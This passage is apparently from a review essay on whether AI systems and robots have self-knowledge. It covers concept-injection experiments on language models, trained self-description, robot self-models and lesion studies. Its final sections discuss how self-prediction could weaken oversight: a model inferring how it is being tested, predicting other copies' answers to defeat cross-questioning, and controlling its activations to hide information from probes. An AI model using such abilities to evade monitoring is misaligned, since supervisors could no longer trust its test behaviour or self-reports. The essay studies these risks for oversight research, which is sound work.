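In a second experiment, other models saw the prompt and the finished sentence and judged the writer's temperature. The writers did no better than these outside judges, and neither did better than chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, lists this result among the negative results on privileged access. The test was hard to pass because, in ordinary language models, the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores for the possible next words. The setting therefore affects the network only through the words that the software picks,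 which the outside judges can also read. The result shows that the models have no access to this setting, but it gives no reason to expect that they would do no better than outside judges on states that the network itself computes.

Input text can contain clues even to labels taken from a model's activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed a model short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her, and used its activations to sort the descriptions into two groups. The model saw some descriptions with their group labels and then had to label new ones. Singh and colleagues point out that one way of forming the groups began with whether each action was wrong, which is apparent from the text. When they scrambled those moral judgements before forming the groups, Llama 3.1 8B was barely more accurate than if it had always chosen the larger group.

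The researchers had also formed groups according to the main way the activations varied, without using moral judgements. But a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well with these groups. Neither result proves that the model lacks access to its activations, since the scrambled groups may just have been hard to learn from a few examples. But the original success no longer counts as evidence of such access.

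### Injecting a concept

If researchers change a model's activations but leave the text alone, an observer who sees only the text has no evidence of the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study that first appeared in 2025, Lindsey (2026) made such changes to the company's Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations while the model answered a different prompt, which explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one.

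A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the injected concept, named that concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model, including Opus 4.1, reported one.

Suppose half of all trials include an injection. A model that detects 20% of them and never raises a false alarm is right on 60% of trials, compared with 50% for an observer who sees only the prompt. The advantage is small, but the observer can't reduce it without looking inside the model. An engineer with access to the activations could do much better, probably by subtracting a recording of a normal run on the same prompt, which takes very little computation. Song and colleagues might count that recording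 as special knowledge.

Lindsey checked some simpler explanations. An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes, but it did not do so on unrelated yes-or-no questions. It might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as dust, and the model could do that by claiming to detect a thought about it. So Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injected thought on 18% of 50 trials.

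Other results suggest the ability is fragile. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything even though the concept affected its reply, as when it added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies hinted at the concept. Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that makes a chatbot, raised so many false alarms that none did better than chance overall.

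In a separate experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended on the earlier activations. The model was wrong about having chosen the word, much like people who defend a photograph they had rejected. But its mistake is evidence that it uses an internal record of what it was about to say.

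### What is the model detecting?

Other researchers have since found similar behaviour in open models. According to Singh and colleagues' review, Theia Vogel (2025) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a suitable prompt. Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned a related model for the task, and it detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, describes work suggesting that a model can suppress the signal of an injection in its answer while the probabilities of its possible next words still reveal it.

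Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models can tell that something is odd but can't reliably tell what it is. In their experiments, models often guessed a common word. Such guesses can't fully explain the results for Opus 4.1, which named the right concept on a fifth of trials, with concepts drawn from a random list of 50 words. But Lindsey kept injecting the pattern while the model replied, so the model could have noticed an anomaly and then said "dust" only because the injection was pushing it towards that word. On this account, the model needed some access to its own state to detect the injection, but not to name the concept.

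Singh and colleagues ask what the detection consists of. They added "gaslight" trials, which had no injection but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these trials as injections. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and no manipulation, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no manipulation. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the three-way test.

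These models probably detect irregularity in general. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. Their results also leave open whether models have privileged access, because a model that detects irregularity in general still has information that a text-only observer lacks when researchers alter its activations. Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's design meets this condition. They object to the stronger claim that the model represents its own state *as* its state, and say that even passing their three-way test would not prove it.

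A general alarm could still be useful. A robot with a light that came on whenever something was wrong, in its motors or its instructions, could stop and call an engineer, but it could not tell her what the problem was. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found that the components that report anomalies in a language model also help a trained model report some of its ordinary internal signals, so the alarm may be part of a more general mechanism. The paper takes no position on whether untrained models have privileged access, because testing this would require training a different model to predict the same reports.

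### Training models to report on themselves

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to Morris and colleagues' study of people choosing homes. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that the models could not have picked up elsewhere. For each of 100 imaginary buyers, they drew random weights for five attributes of a product, such as a refrigerator, and trained the models on choices that followed those weights, but never on the weights themselves.

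The models' reported weights correlated with the weights that governed their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Versions without this training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models could not have got their answers from common sense about buyers. Training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new products. It also helped the models report weights they had before the experiment.

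Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result they know of. But the comparison is unequal because the untrained versions had seen none of the choices, whereas the observers in the human study saw them all. A second model trained on the same choices would have been the right comparison. The models may also have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled them later, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge.

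In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did train other models for comparison. They worked with *features*, patterns in a model's activations that respond to some kind of input. A good description of a feature that becomes active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would be "city names". They fed features of Llama 3.1 8B into several models in place of a word, and trained each model to produce the description. They then tested the models on new features and on complete activations, which the training had not included. The table gives the scores out of 100.

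| Model giving the description | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (described itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models explain themselves better than other models can, even larger ones. The target did explain itself better than Qwen and the 70B model did. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, did about as well as the target, and so did the Instruct version on new features. Like the near-twin experiment, this suggests that the advantage comes from similarity to the target rather than from being the same model.

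All of these models received the same feature as input, so the outsiders had the signal too. The comparison therefore tests premise 3 of the argument for privileged access, that a signal comes in a form the agent can use, and not premise 2, that an outsider has to infer the signal from behaviour. A model needed fewer examples to learn to read its own signals. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing new features, while Qwen reached 35% of a lower final score.

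In two further tests, models predicted how an intervention would change Qwen3-8B's output. In the first, the researchers replaced part of Qwen's activity on "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of". After training, Qwen exactly predicted the outcome 64.0% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 54.1% of the time. In the second, the researchers removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question. Qwen scored 83.4% after training and Llama scored 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored 5.0% on the first test and 8.9% on the second. Neither test included another model closely related to Qwen.

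The hint result seems to conflict with Binder and colleagues' finding that models have no advantage in predicting whether they will give in to a user. The results may differ because the effect of removing a hint depends on which answer the model would have chosen anyway, and a model can often work out its own answer better than another model can. An outsider allowed to run Qwen could also delete the hint and run it again.

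### The architecture objection

Singh and colleagues argue that results like those of Li and colleagues follow from the architecture. A model can process its own activations without translation because they are already in its internal code, whereas another model has to learn to translate them. They conclude that this advantage is not evidence of introspection "in the psychological sense".

"Architecture" has to mean more than the general layout of the network, because performance depends on how similar the models' activations are. Qwen3 8B is similar to Llama 3.1 8B in layout and size, but it was much worse at describing Llama's complete activations. When Li and colleagues first taught the 70B model to translate Llama 3.1 8B's activations into its own, its score on new features rose from 63.9 to 74.1.

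The objection is convincing against the psychological claim. A person can read her own handwriting easily without a special faculty of self-observation, and a model may likewise describe its own features with the same processes it uses to understand words. These experiments give no evidence of a separate mechanism for self-observation.

But the objection doesn't defeat Song and colleagues' computation-based definition, which leaves open where an advantage comes from. The robot's planner also owes its advantage to the way its builders wired it. An outsider has to translate, and an agent that doesn't have to can know more with the same effort. The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the target, so it used far more computation for each answer and still did worse. The objection therefore explains why premise 3 might be true of language models.

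The near-twins are a more serious problem for the computation-based claim, because that definition requires the agent to do better than *every* third party with the same computation, and Llama 3 8B, which is the same size as the target, did just as well. An outsider can also learn a translation once and use it for every later question. Whether this training counts towards the outsider's computation depends on the definition, as it did for the mechanic who learned to hear the robot's whine. Llama 3.1 8B therefore has an advantage over unrelated models and over any outsider that hasn't learned the translation, but not over its close relatives.

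### Does self-knowledge grow with capability?

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and more capable systems might do better. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's study, had the highest net success at detecting injected thoughts. Among the other models he tested, success did not depend strongly on capability.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested a different kind of self-knowledge: whether what a model says about itself predicts how it behaves in other contexts. It covered twelve models from six laboratories on nine public benchmarks, and compared their self-descriptions with an outside view based on behaviour and with answers to questions about a generic subject. It concluded that the self-descriptions were largely generic, and that more capable models did not describe themselves any better.

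The two findings are compatible because an injected thought is a current state, while the self-descriptions concern lasting dispositions. A model could get better at noticing a disturbance in its activations and still describe its own habits as it would describe any chatbot's.

The last table shows what each study compared and how equal the comparison was.

| Study | Target | Comparison observer | Equality of resources | Result |
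|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of a model's short answers | Another model trained on the target's behaviour | Same examples, but different earlier training | Advantage of 13 to 17 points between GPT-4o and Llama, but none for giving in to users |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Claims about a model's behaviour | Another model trained on the same claims | Same examples | Tie |
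| *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* | Probabilities of sentences and words | Other models, including near-twins | Same prompts and no extra training | No advantage beyond similarity |
| Song and colleagues | Temperature setting | Other models | Same prompt and sentence | Tie at chance |
| Singh and colleagues, activation labels | Groups formed from activations | Simple classifier that sees only the input | Same number of examples, less computation for the classifier | Classifier does as well or better |
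| Lindsey | Injected concepts | None | No comparison | About 20% success for Opus 4.1, with no false alarms in 100 trials |
| Singh and colleagues, injection | Injected concepts and manipulated prompts | None | No comparison | Models confuse the two |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights behind choices | Same models without the training | Very unequal | Correlations of about 0.5 against about zero |
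| Li and colleagues, features | Meaning of internal features | Other models trained on the same descriptions | Same examples and features, with more computation for the 70B model | Advantage over unrelated and larger models, tie with Llama 3 8B |
| Li and colleagues, interventions | Effects of changed activations or removed hints | An unrelated model with the same training | Same examples | Advantages of 10 and 25 points |

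## Do self-models improve control in machines?

An agent can have information about itself without behaving any better. A language model, for example, might detect a disturbance in its own activations without changing its behaviour. And if a robot works better after engineers give it a self-model, the improvement might come from the extra computing power added with it. To find out whether a self-model improves control, researchers have to add, remove or damage it, keep everything else as similar as they can, and measure the effect on behaviour.

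The result can depend on the kind of damage. The carrying robot's planner reads "jumpy" or "calm" from a wire, and routes the robot around the noisy workshop on jumpy days. If an engineer tampers with the wire and the planner still trusts it, each route has the same payoff as before.

| State of the wire | Jumpy day | Calm day | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Detour: 7 | Workshop: 8 | 7.5 |
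| Stuck on "jumpy" | Detour: 7 | Detour: 7 | 7 |
| Stuck on "calm" | Workshop: 1 | Workshop: 8 | 4.5 |
| Reversed | Workshop: 1 | Detour: 7 | 4 |

Cutting the wire lowers the average by 0.5 if a dead wire reads "jumpy", and by 3 if it reads "calm". With the readings reversed, the robot does worse than one with no self-model, which averages 4.5. So a fall in performance after damage shows the planner was using the signal, but not how much the signal helped. A planner designed to work without the wire could have stored the average drop rate and earned 7.

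### A robot that re-learned its own body

In 2006 the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot whose software contained no description of its shape. The robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. It first made a random movement and recorded the tilt. A program then searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted roughly the same way.

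Quite different bodies can fit the same few readings, so the program next looked for the movement for which the 15 candidates' predictions differed most. If some candidates had a short left leg and others a long one, for example, pushing off with that leg would help distinguish them. The robot made the chosen movement, and the program revised the candidates to fit the new reading. After 16 rounds, the program used the most accurate candidate to find a gait in simulation, then ran it on the real robot.

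Bongard, Zykov and Lipson compared this method with two versions that moved at random. One did all its modelling after the 16 movements, and the other did some after each movement. All three used 16 movements and about 250,000 internal simulations. Over 30 runs of each, the version that chose its movements was more likely to find the right body plan, and its final models were more accurate on average. Modelling after each random movement worked no better than modelling at the end, so the benefit came from using the current self-models to decide what to try next.

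The robot had no blueprint to check its self-model against, but the disagreement among its candidate models gave a rough indication of how far to trust them. Across the 30 runs, this disagreement correlated with their actual error at 0.425.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program started from its existing body plan and could change only the size of the limbs, which made the diagnosis easier. It inferred that one leg was shorter and produced a new gait that kept the robot moving forward. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes the robot as detecting a mismatch between its self-model and its observations, inferring the damage, and only then learning a new behaviour.

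Before the damage, gaits planned with the self-model moved the robot forward consistently, while 30 random behaviours did not. Any sensible method should beat random movement, so a better comparison is with trial-and-error learning on the real machine. According to Scientific American, earlier robots might have tried hundreds of thousands of movements to recover from an injury, and Bongard pointed out that a planetary rover that did this might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The T-Resilience paper lists a different four-legged robot, also with eight joints, whose learning took 80 minutes in 2001.

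Bongard and his colleagues did not test a robot without a self-model for comparison, so their experiment doesn't measure how many movements the self-model saved. It does show that 16 movements can be enough. The self-model moved nearly all of the trial and error into simulation, where a fall can't damage the robot.

### Recovering with and without a diagnosis

Later robots learned more detailed self-models. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) explains that a robot can reuse its self-model when the task changes if it keeps that model separate from its model of the surroundings and the task. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a robot that learned from random movements which parts of space its body would occupy at given joint angles. It used the same model for several planning tasks and to detect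 and identify damage, such as a broken motor.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) trained a self-model using a single ordinary camera, whereas earlier work had used five carefully calibrated depth cameras. They filmed a small robot arm with four joints as it moved through its range, and collected 12,000 images with the joint angles for each. Their network learned to predict, for any set of angles, whether the arm would occupy a given point. They compared its predictions on 2,000 new images with two simple methods: picking a training image at random, and picking the one with the most similar joint angles. The self-model had the lowest error in all three tests.

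The program could use this model to plan the arm's movements without any equations for the arm's geometry. To reach a target, it calculated which small changes in the joint angles would bring the predicted position of the tip closer, made those changes and repeated the calculation. The arm traced a spiral through the air this way. To avoid obstacles, the program used one model of the whole arm to predict collisions and another of the tip to guide the search for a path.

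Hu and colleagues then replaced one link of the arm with a bent one. The camera images no longer matched the predictions, so the arm had evidence that its body had changed. They retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images of the bent arm, and its prediction error fell. But they measured recovery by prediction accuracy. A better self-model should also help the bent arm trace its spiral again, but showing this would require a separate test against a bent arm that kept the old model.

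Other robots recover from damage without working out what is wrong. The press material for *Robots that can adapt like animals* describes a six-legged robot with a large, premade map of walking gaits and how well each performs. Once damaged, the robot uses the map to find a way to keep walking. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes robots made of legs that can each work alone. To prepare one of these robots for losing parts, the researchers trained a single controller to imitate experts that had each learned to cope with a particular kind of damage. They then tested the controller on kinds of damage it had not been trained on, severing more and more modules.

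The six-legged robot still has a self-model in the broad sense, because its map predicts how well its own gaits will work. The modular robot may not need one, because its controller could respond to the sensor readings typical of a missing leg without representing that the leg is missing. So a robot can adapt to an injury without explicitly diagnosing it, provided somebody has prepared the robot for injuries. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's robot had no ready-made responses to draw on.

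### A model of one's own attention

An agent can model its attention as well as its body. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed that the brain controls its attention using an *attention schema*, a simplified model of what it is attending to. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) tested whether such a model is useful. The agent played a game in which it had to catch a ball, and it could see clearly only inside a small window that it moved around the screen. Its attention schema was a simple representation of the window's position.

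With the schema, the agent learned to keep the window on the ball and catch it. When the researchers disabled the schema after training, performance fell sharply. Agents that never had it learned poorly.

The second comparison is more useful because an agent that trains without the signal has a chance to find another method. An agent that has learned to rely on the signal will usually do badly when it disappears, like the carrying robot with a wire stuck on "calm". Wilterson and Graziano also arranged the task so that the agents trained without the signal received enough information, in principle, to learn it. This suggests that the schema helped by presenting the information in a form the agent could easily use, which is what premise 3 of the argument for privileged access requires.

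However, the researchers supplied the schema themselves. Almost any controller works better when it receives the position of the thing it controls, whether that is a window of attention or a crane. The experiment shows that this self-information is useful, but not that an agent would develop it on its own.

### Networks that predict their own activations

In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), Vickram Premakumar and colleagues trained networks to classify images or text, and gave some of them the extra task of predicting their own internal activations, which had no obvious use. The networks with this extra task became simpler, with less variation in their connection strengths and a lower score on a mathematical measure of complexity. The effect grew as self-prediction got more weight in training.

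A network can reduce its errors about itself by predicting itself better or by becoming easier to predict. Becoming easier to predict could make the carrying robot worse at carrying loads. On jumpy days it drops its load on 80% of noisy trips, so a planner that always forecasts a drop on those trips is wrong 20% of the time. If the builders changed the reflex so that it fired on every noisy trip, the forecast would always be right, but the robot would drop more loads, and the workshop route on a jumpy day would be worth −1 instead of 1.

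The result therefore concerns how self-prediction affects a network's structure, and doesn't show that the networks made better decisions. It may still matter to people who want to understand such systems. Li, who studies whether models can explain themselves, expects a related benefit from training language models to behave as their own explanations describe. She thinks this would push them towards mechanisms that people can describe, and make their behaviour more consistent across situations.

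### Removing the self-model after training

A *lesion study* removes part of a system to find out what that part does. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, performed one on small agents in a simulated grid world. An agent saw one of two noisy signals and had to move to the matching zone. On half the trials, it then gave a confidence rating from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the agent had chosen correctly and lost one otherwise. Any lower rating counted as no bet and left the score unchanged.

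The agent kept information about the signal in a small memory called a workspace. Its self-model was a separate network that was not given the grid. It condensed the contents of the workspace, the agent's other memory, the actions the agent currently favoured and two measures of uncertainty into a summary. Phua trained the agent to imitate a program that always chose the right action, and also trained its confidence to predict whether its choice would be correct.

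After training, Phua replaced the self-model's summary with zeros and changed nothing else. Average accuracy across 20 agents with different random seeds fell only from 88.5% to 88.2%. Phua measured the quality of the confidence ratings by the probability that a correct choice gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, where 1 is perfect discrimination and 0.5 is chance. This measure fell from 0.92 to exactly 0.50 in every agent, because the agents now gave almost the same rating, about 0.54, every time.

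Phua compares this with *blindsight*, in which people with brain damage can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, though he stresses that his agents are not conscious. But his design partly built in this result. The part that produced the confidence ratings received input only from the self-model, while the part that chose actions read the workspace directly. Removing the self-model cut off the information behind the ratings, so they could no longer reflect whether a choice was right. A stricter test of whether the agent needed a self-model would be to give the confidence part direct access to the workspace, train it again and compare the two versions.

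Losing calibrated confidence also reduced the agent's potential winnings less than one might expect from the fall from 0.92 to 0.50. A constant rating of 0.54 means betting every time, which at 88.2% accuracy earns an average of 0.882 − 0.118 = 0.764 points per bet offered. An equally accurate agent that knew exactly when it was wrong would decline every losing bet and earn 0.882, so perfect self-knowledge would add only 0.118. In a related test, the intact agents declined 4.4% of bets, which could have saved them at most 0.044 points per bet offered. Good confidence ratings would add more to the winnings of an agent that was wrong more often or lost more when it was wrong.

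Phua also tried the reverse, keeping the self-model but removing the workspace it monitored. The confidence measure fell to about 0.49, so the self-model could not produce useful ratings by itself. In another experiment, he added noise to the workspace. Agents built with a self-model withstood the noise better than agents with only a workspace, but they did so even when Phua switched the self-model off and let the actions depend directly on the workspace. He therefore warns against attributing the robustness entirely to the self-model.

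### Do language models act on their own confidence?

Language models have no separate self-model component that a researcher can remove, but they may still have information about how likely they are to be right. Binder and colleagues review studies in which a model predicts, before answering a question, whether its answer will be correct. Several found that training in this skill carried over to new kinds of question, though the methods varied widely. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) also tested whether models predicted their own success better than another model's. Binder and colleagues call the results, from models about as capable as GPT-3, mixed but generally positive. Aoki and colleagues add that the accuracy of such confidence estimates often depends on the prompt or on further training.

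Good estimates help only if they affect what the system does. Suppose a medical chatbot gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for referring the patient to a doctor. It should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Suppose also that it is right 70% of the time overall, and that an internal signal splits the questions into two halves, one it answers with 95% accuracy and the other with 45%.

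| What the chatbot does | Average points per question |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −0.2 |
| Answers a random half | −0.1 |
| Refers every patient | 0 |
| Answers only when the signal is high | 0.4 |

A chatbot that has the signal but answers everything gets −0.2, the same as one without the signal. The random half shows the opposite case, where the chatbot abstains but has no signal for when to do so.

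Ji and colleagues separate two requirements. A system must interpret the signal correctly and have a rule that turns it into a suitable action. They describe current models' ability to correct themselves as fragile and often dependent on prompts, separate checking programs or other outside support. If a chatbot refers the right patients only because separate software reads its confidence and blocks doubtful answers, the combined system uses the information, but the model alone might have answered every question.

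Abstaining on the right questions is also weak evidence that a model is using information about itself. Like an animal that opts out when a stimulus is faint, the model could be reacting only to the question, for example by referring any patient who mentions a rare disease. A better test would change the model's internal confidence signal while keeping the question the same, much like flipping the robot's register. If the model then states a different level of confidence but answers just as often, it is reporting the signal without using it to decide whether to answer.

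### Neurofeedback

In such a test, the researchers change the model's internal state, whereas *neurofeedback* experiments test whether the subject can change its own. In one human version, a scanner records a person's brain activity while she looks at a face, and a program converts the activity into a score that sets the size of a circle on a screen. She knows only that she should make the circle bigger. People can learn by trial and error to produce the activity that raises the score. The experimenter can then check whether, for example, the person finds the face more attractive. Aoki and colleagues cite studies in which neurofeedback reduced fear or relieved symptoms of depression.

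Ji-An and colleagues adapted the method to language models. As in their labelling experiment, they showed a model sentences with labels taken from its activations, here by a probe that separated morally good sentences from bad ones. They then asked it to write a new sentence matching one of the labels. The probe's readings moved in the requested direction, and they concluded that models can control their own activations.

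Aoki and colleagues point out that a model could do this without any access to its activations. If the sentences with one label all describe acts of kindness, the model can write another kind sentence, and the kind words will change its activations. Anyone reading the examples could work out what to write.

In another version, Ji-An and colleagues replaced the model's output with a fixed sentence, so the words were the same for both labels. Aoki and colleagues think this doesn't solve the problem. The model may still have been preparing to write something kind, and its activations could reflect that plan while the fixed sentence appeared.

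### Raising a score without changing the words

Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test. They told a model to maximise a score but to reply only with one given sentence, such as a neutral remark from a film review. After each reply, a probe read the model's activations and the model received a score from 0 to 100. They repeated this 50 times for each sentence. Nothing in the conversation explained what the score measured, so someone reading it could not tell which internal feature the model was supposed to change.

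The score rose as the activations became more positive in one condition and more negative in another, and it was random in a third. A model that could control the activations should move them in opposite directions in the first two conditions. The study tested four open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion. It used probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth at five depths in each network.

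In the middle of the networks, the activations for sentiment became more positive over time in all three conditions, even the one that rewarded negativity, so most of that change had nothing to do with the goal. The researchers then compared the two opposite goals after the last turn, using both the probe's readings and the models' own judgements of the sentence. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction, including 24 of the 40 for sentiment but only 8 of the 40 for truth. The smaller Qwen model showed such a difference in 19 of its 30 comparisons, and the larger one in 6. Every difference was small, at less than half a standard deviation for the probe's readings.

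Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control. But 45 results were significant after correction for multiple tests, more than chance would easily produce. The scores might explain some of them. Once a sentence's activations are more positive than negative, a model receives high scores in the first condition and low scores in the second. Reading high scores, which are good news, could make the activations even more positive without any attempt at control. This possible explanation would fit the concentration of results in sentiment.

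A model that must repeat the same words can still change its activations, because the activations for a sentence also depend on everything earlier in the conversation. Aoki and colleagues also reply to the objection that fixed words leave no room for change by pointing out that human subjects learn to alter their brain activity while looking at an unchanging picture.

The task is also hard because a model has to discover what the score measures as well as change it. Lindsey asked the same Claude models he used in his work on injected thoughts to write a fixed sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. Their activations matched the word more closely when they were told to think about it. But the instructions named the word, so the models didn't need to discover anything about themselves. Aoki and colleagues accept that failure at their task doesn't prove that a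 model can't control its states.

Failure also wouldn't show that a model can't use self-knowledge in other ways. The carrying robot cannot change its register from "jumpy" to "calm", but it can read the register and take the detour. Similarly, a chatbot that can't make itself less confused about a question might still be able to refer the patient to a doctor. Most practical uses of self-prediction only require a system to read its own state and choose its actions accordingly.

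### Self-reports as a tool for oversight

Self-models appeal to people who supervise AI systems because they could ask a system about its self-model. Li says that interpretability methods usually trade accuracy against convenience. Taking a model apart piece by piece can give reliable explanations, but it is slow and needs experts. Reading a model's written reasoning is easy, but the text may not match what led to the answer. She hopes that models trained to describe themselves accurately could offer some of both advantages, and that users could ask them follow-up questions in ordinary language.

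Li thinks self-reports could help researchers decide where to look first in a model's internals, but does not expect them to replace other methods. Researchers would still need to inspect the internals to produce examples for training the model's self-reports, and to check whether the reports are true.

Such reports are useful only if the model has access to the state in question and reports it honestly. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a dangerous tendency, and the other 90 never raise a false alarm. If 8 of the 10 detect the tendency and all 8 report it, then 2 of the 92 models that report no problem have it, or about 2%. If only 4 of those 8 report it, the figure is 6 in 96, or about 6%. If none of them report it, the figure is 10%, the same as before the supervisors asked. The last case is a concern because a tendency to deceive people could also affect what a model says about itself.

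The reports also have to be *robust*, meaning they stay accurate when the model or its situation changes. Li notes that training a model to explain itself may change the behaviour it is explaining, making the explanations used in training out of date. Further training might also damage whatever mechanism produces the reports. A company would therefore have to recheck a model's self-reports after each update.

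Binder and colleagues point out that researchers can easily verify a model's reports about its next word, but not its reports about its goals or about whether it is suffering. Researchers would have to train the model on reports they can check and hope its accuracy carries over to those they can't. In Binder and colleagues' own experiments, self-prediction training showed little sign of carrying over to other kinds of self-knowledge.

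Li also suggests that a model could monitor itself as it works and catch an error or an unsafe plan before acting on it, but someone still has to act on the warning. Ji and colleagues point out that people may overlook a system's signal of uncertainty, misread it or trust it too much, depending on how it appears on the screen and how much effort checking takes. A system that handles 10,000 cases a day and defers on 5% of them leaves 500 for people to review. If they have time for only 100, the other 400 warnings have little effect.

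### When self-prediction works against supervisors

The same abilities could make a system harder to supervise. A model that can predict its own behaviour and knows what its supervisors want can also predict how they will judge it. Binder and colleagues warn that a model with a detailed understanding of its own knowledge and tendencies might work out how people are evaluating it, even if its developers tried to hide this. Good behaviour in a test would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

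Binder and colleagues also consider supervisors who ask several copies of a model about the same events and look for contradictions, much as police question witnesses separately. This works less well if each copy can predict the others' answers by predicting its own. Self-prediction training has not clearly produced this ability so far, but Binder and colleagues do not rule it out for future models.

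Supervisors can read a model's written reasoning or attach probes to its activations, but both methods become less reliable if the model can change what they show. Aoki and colleagues cite Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), who found that models have less control over their written reasoning than over their final answers. Aoki and colleagues take their own weak results as a sign that current models may be less able to hide information from probes than earlier work implied.

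That is limited reassurance, because the tests covered four open models from 2024 and 2025, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The paper recommends repeating such tests as models improve. A model that could reliably raise its score while repeating the same sentence would not necessarily be dangerous, but it would be an early warning that supervisors might soon be unable to rely on probes.
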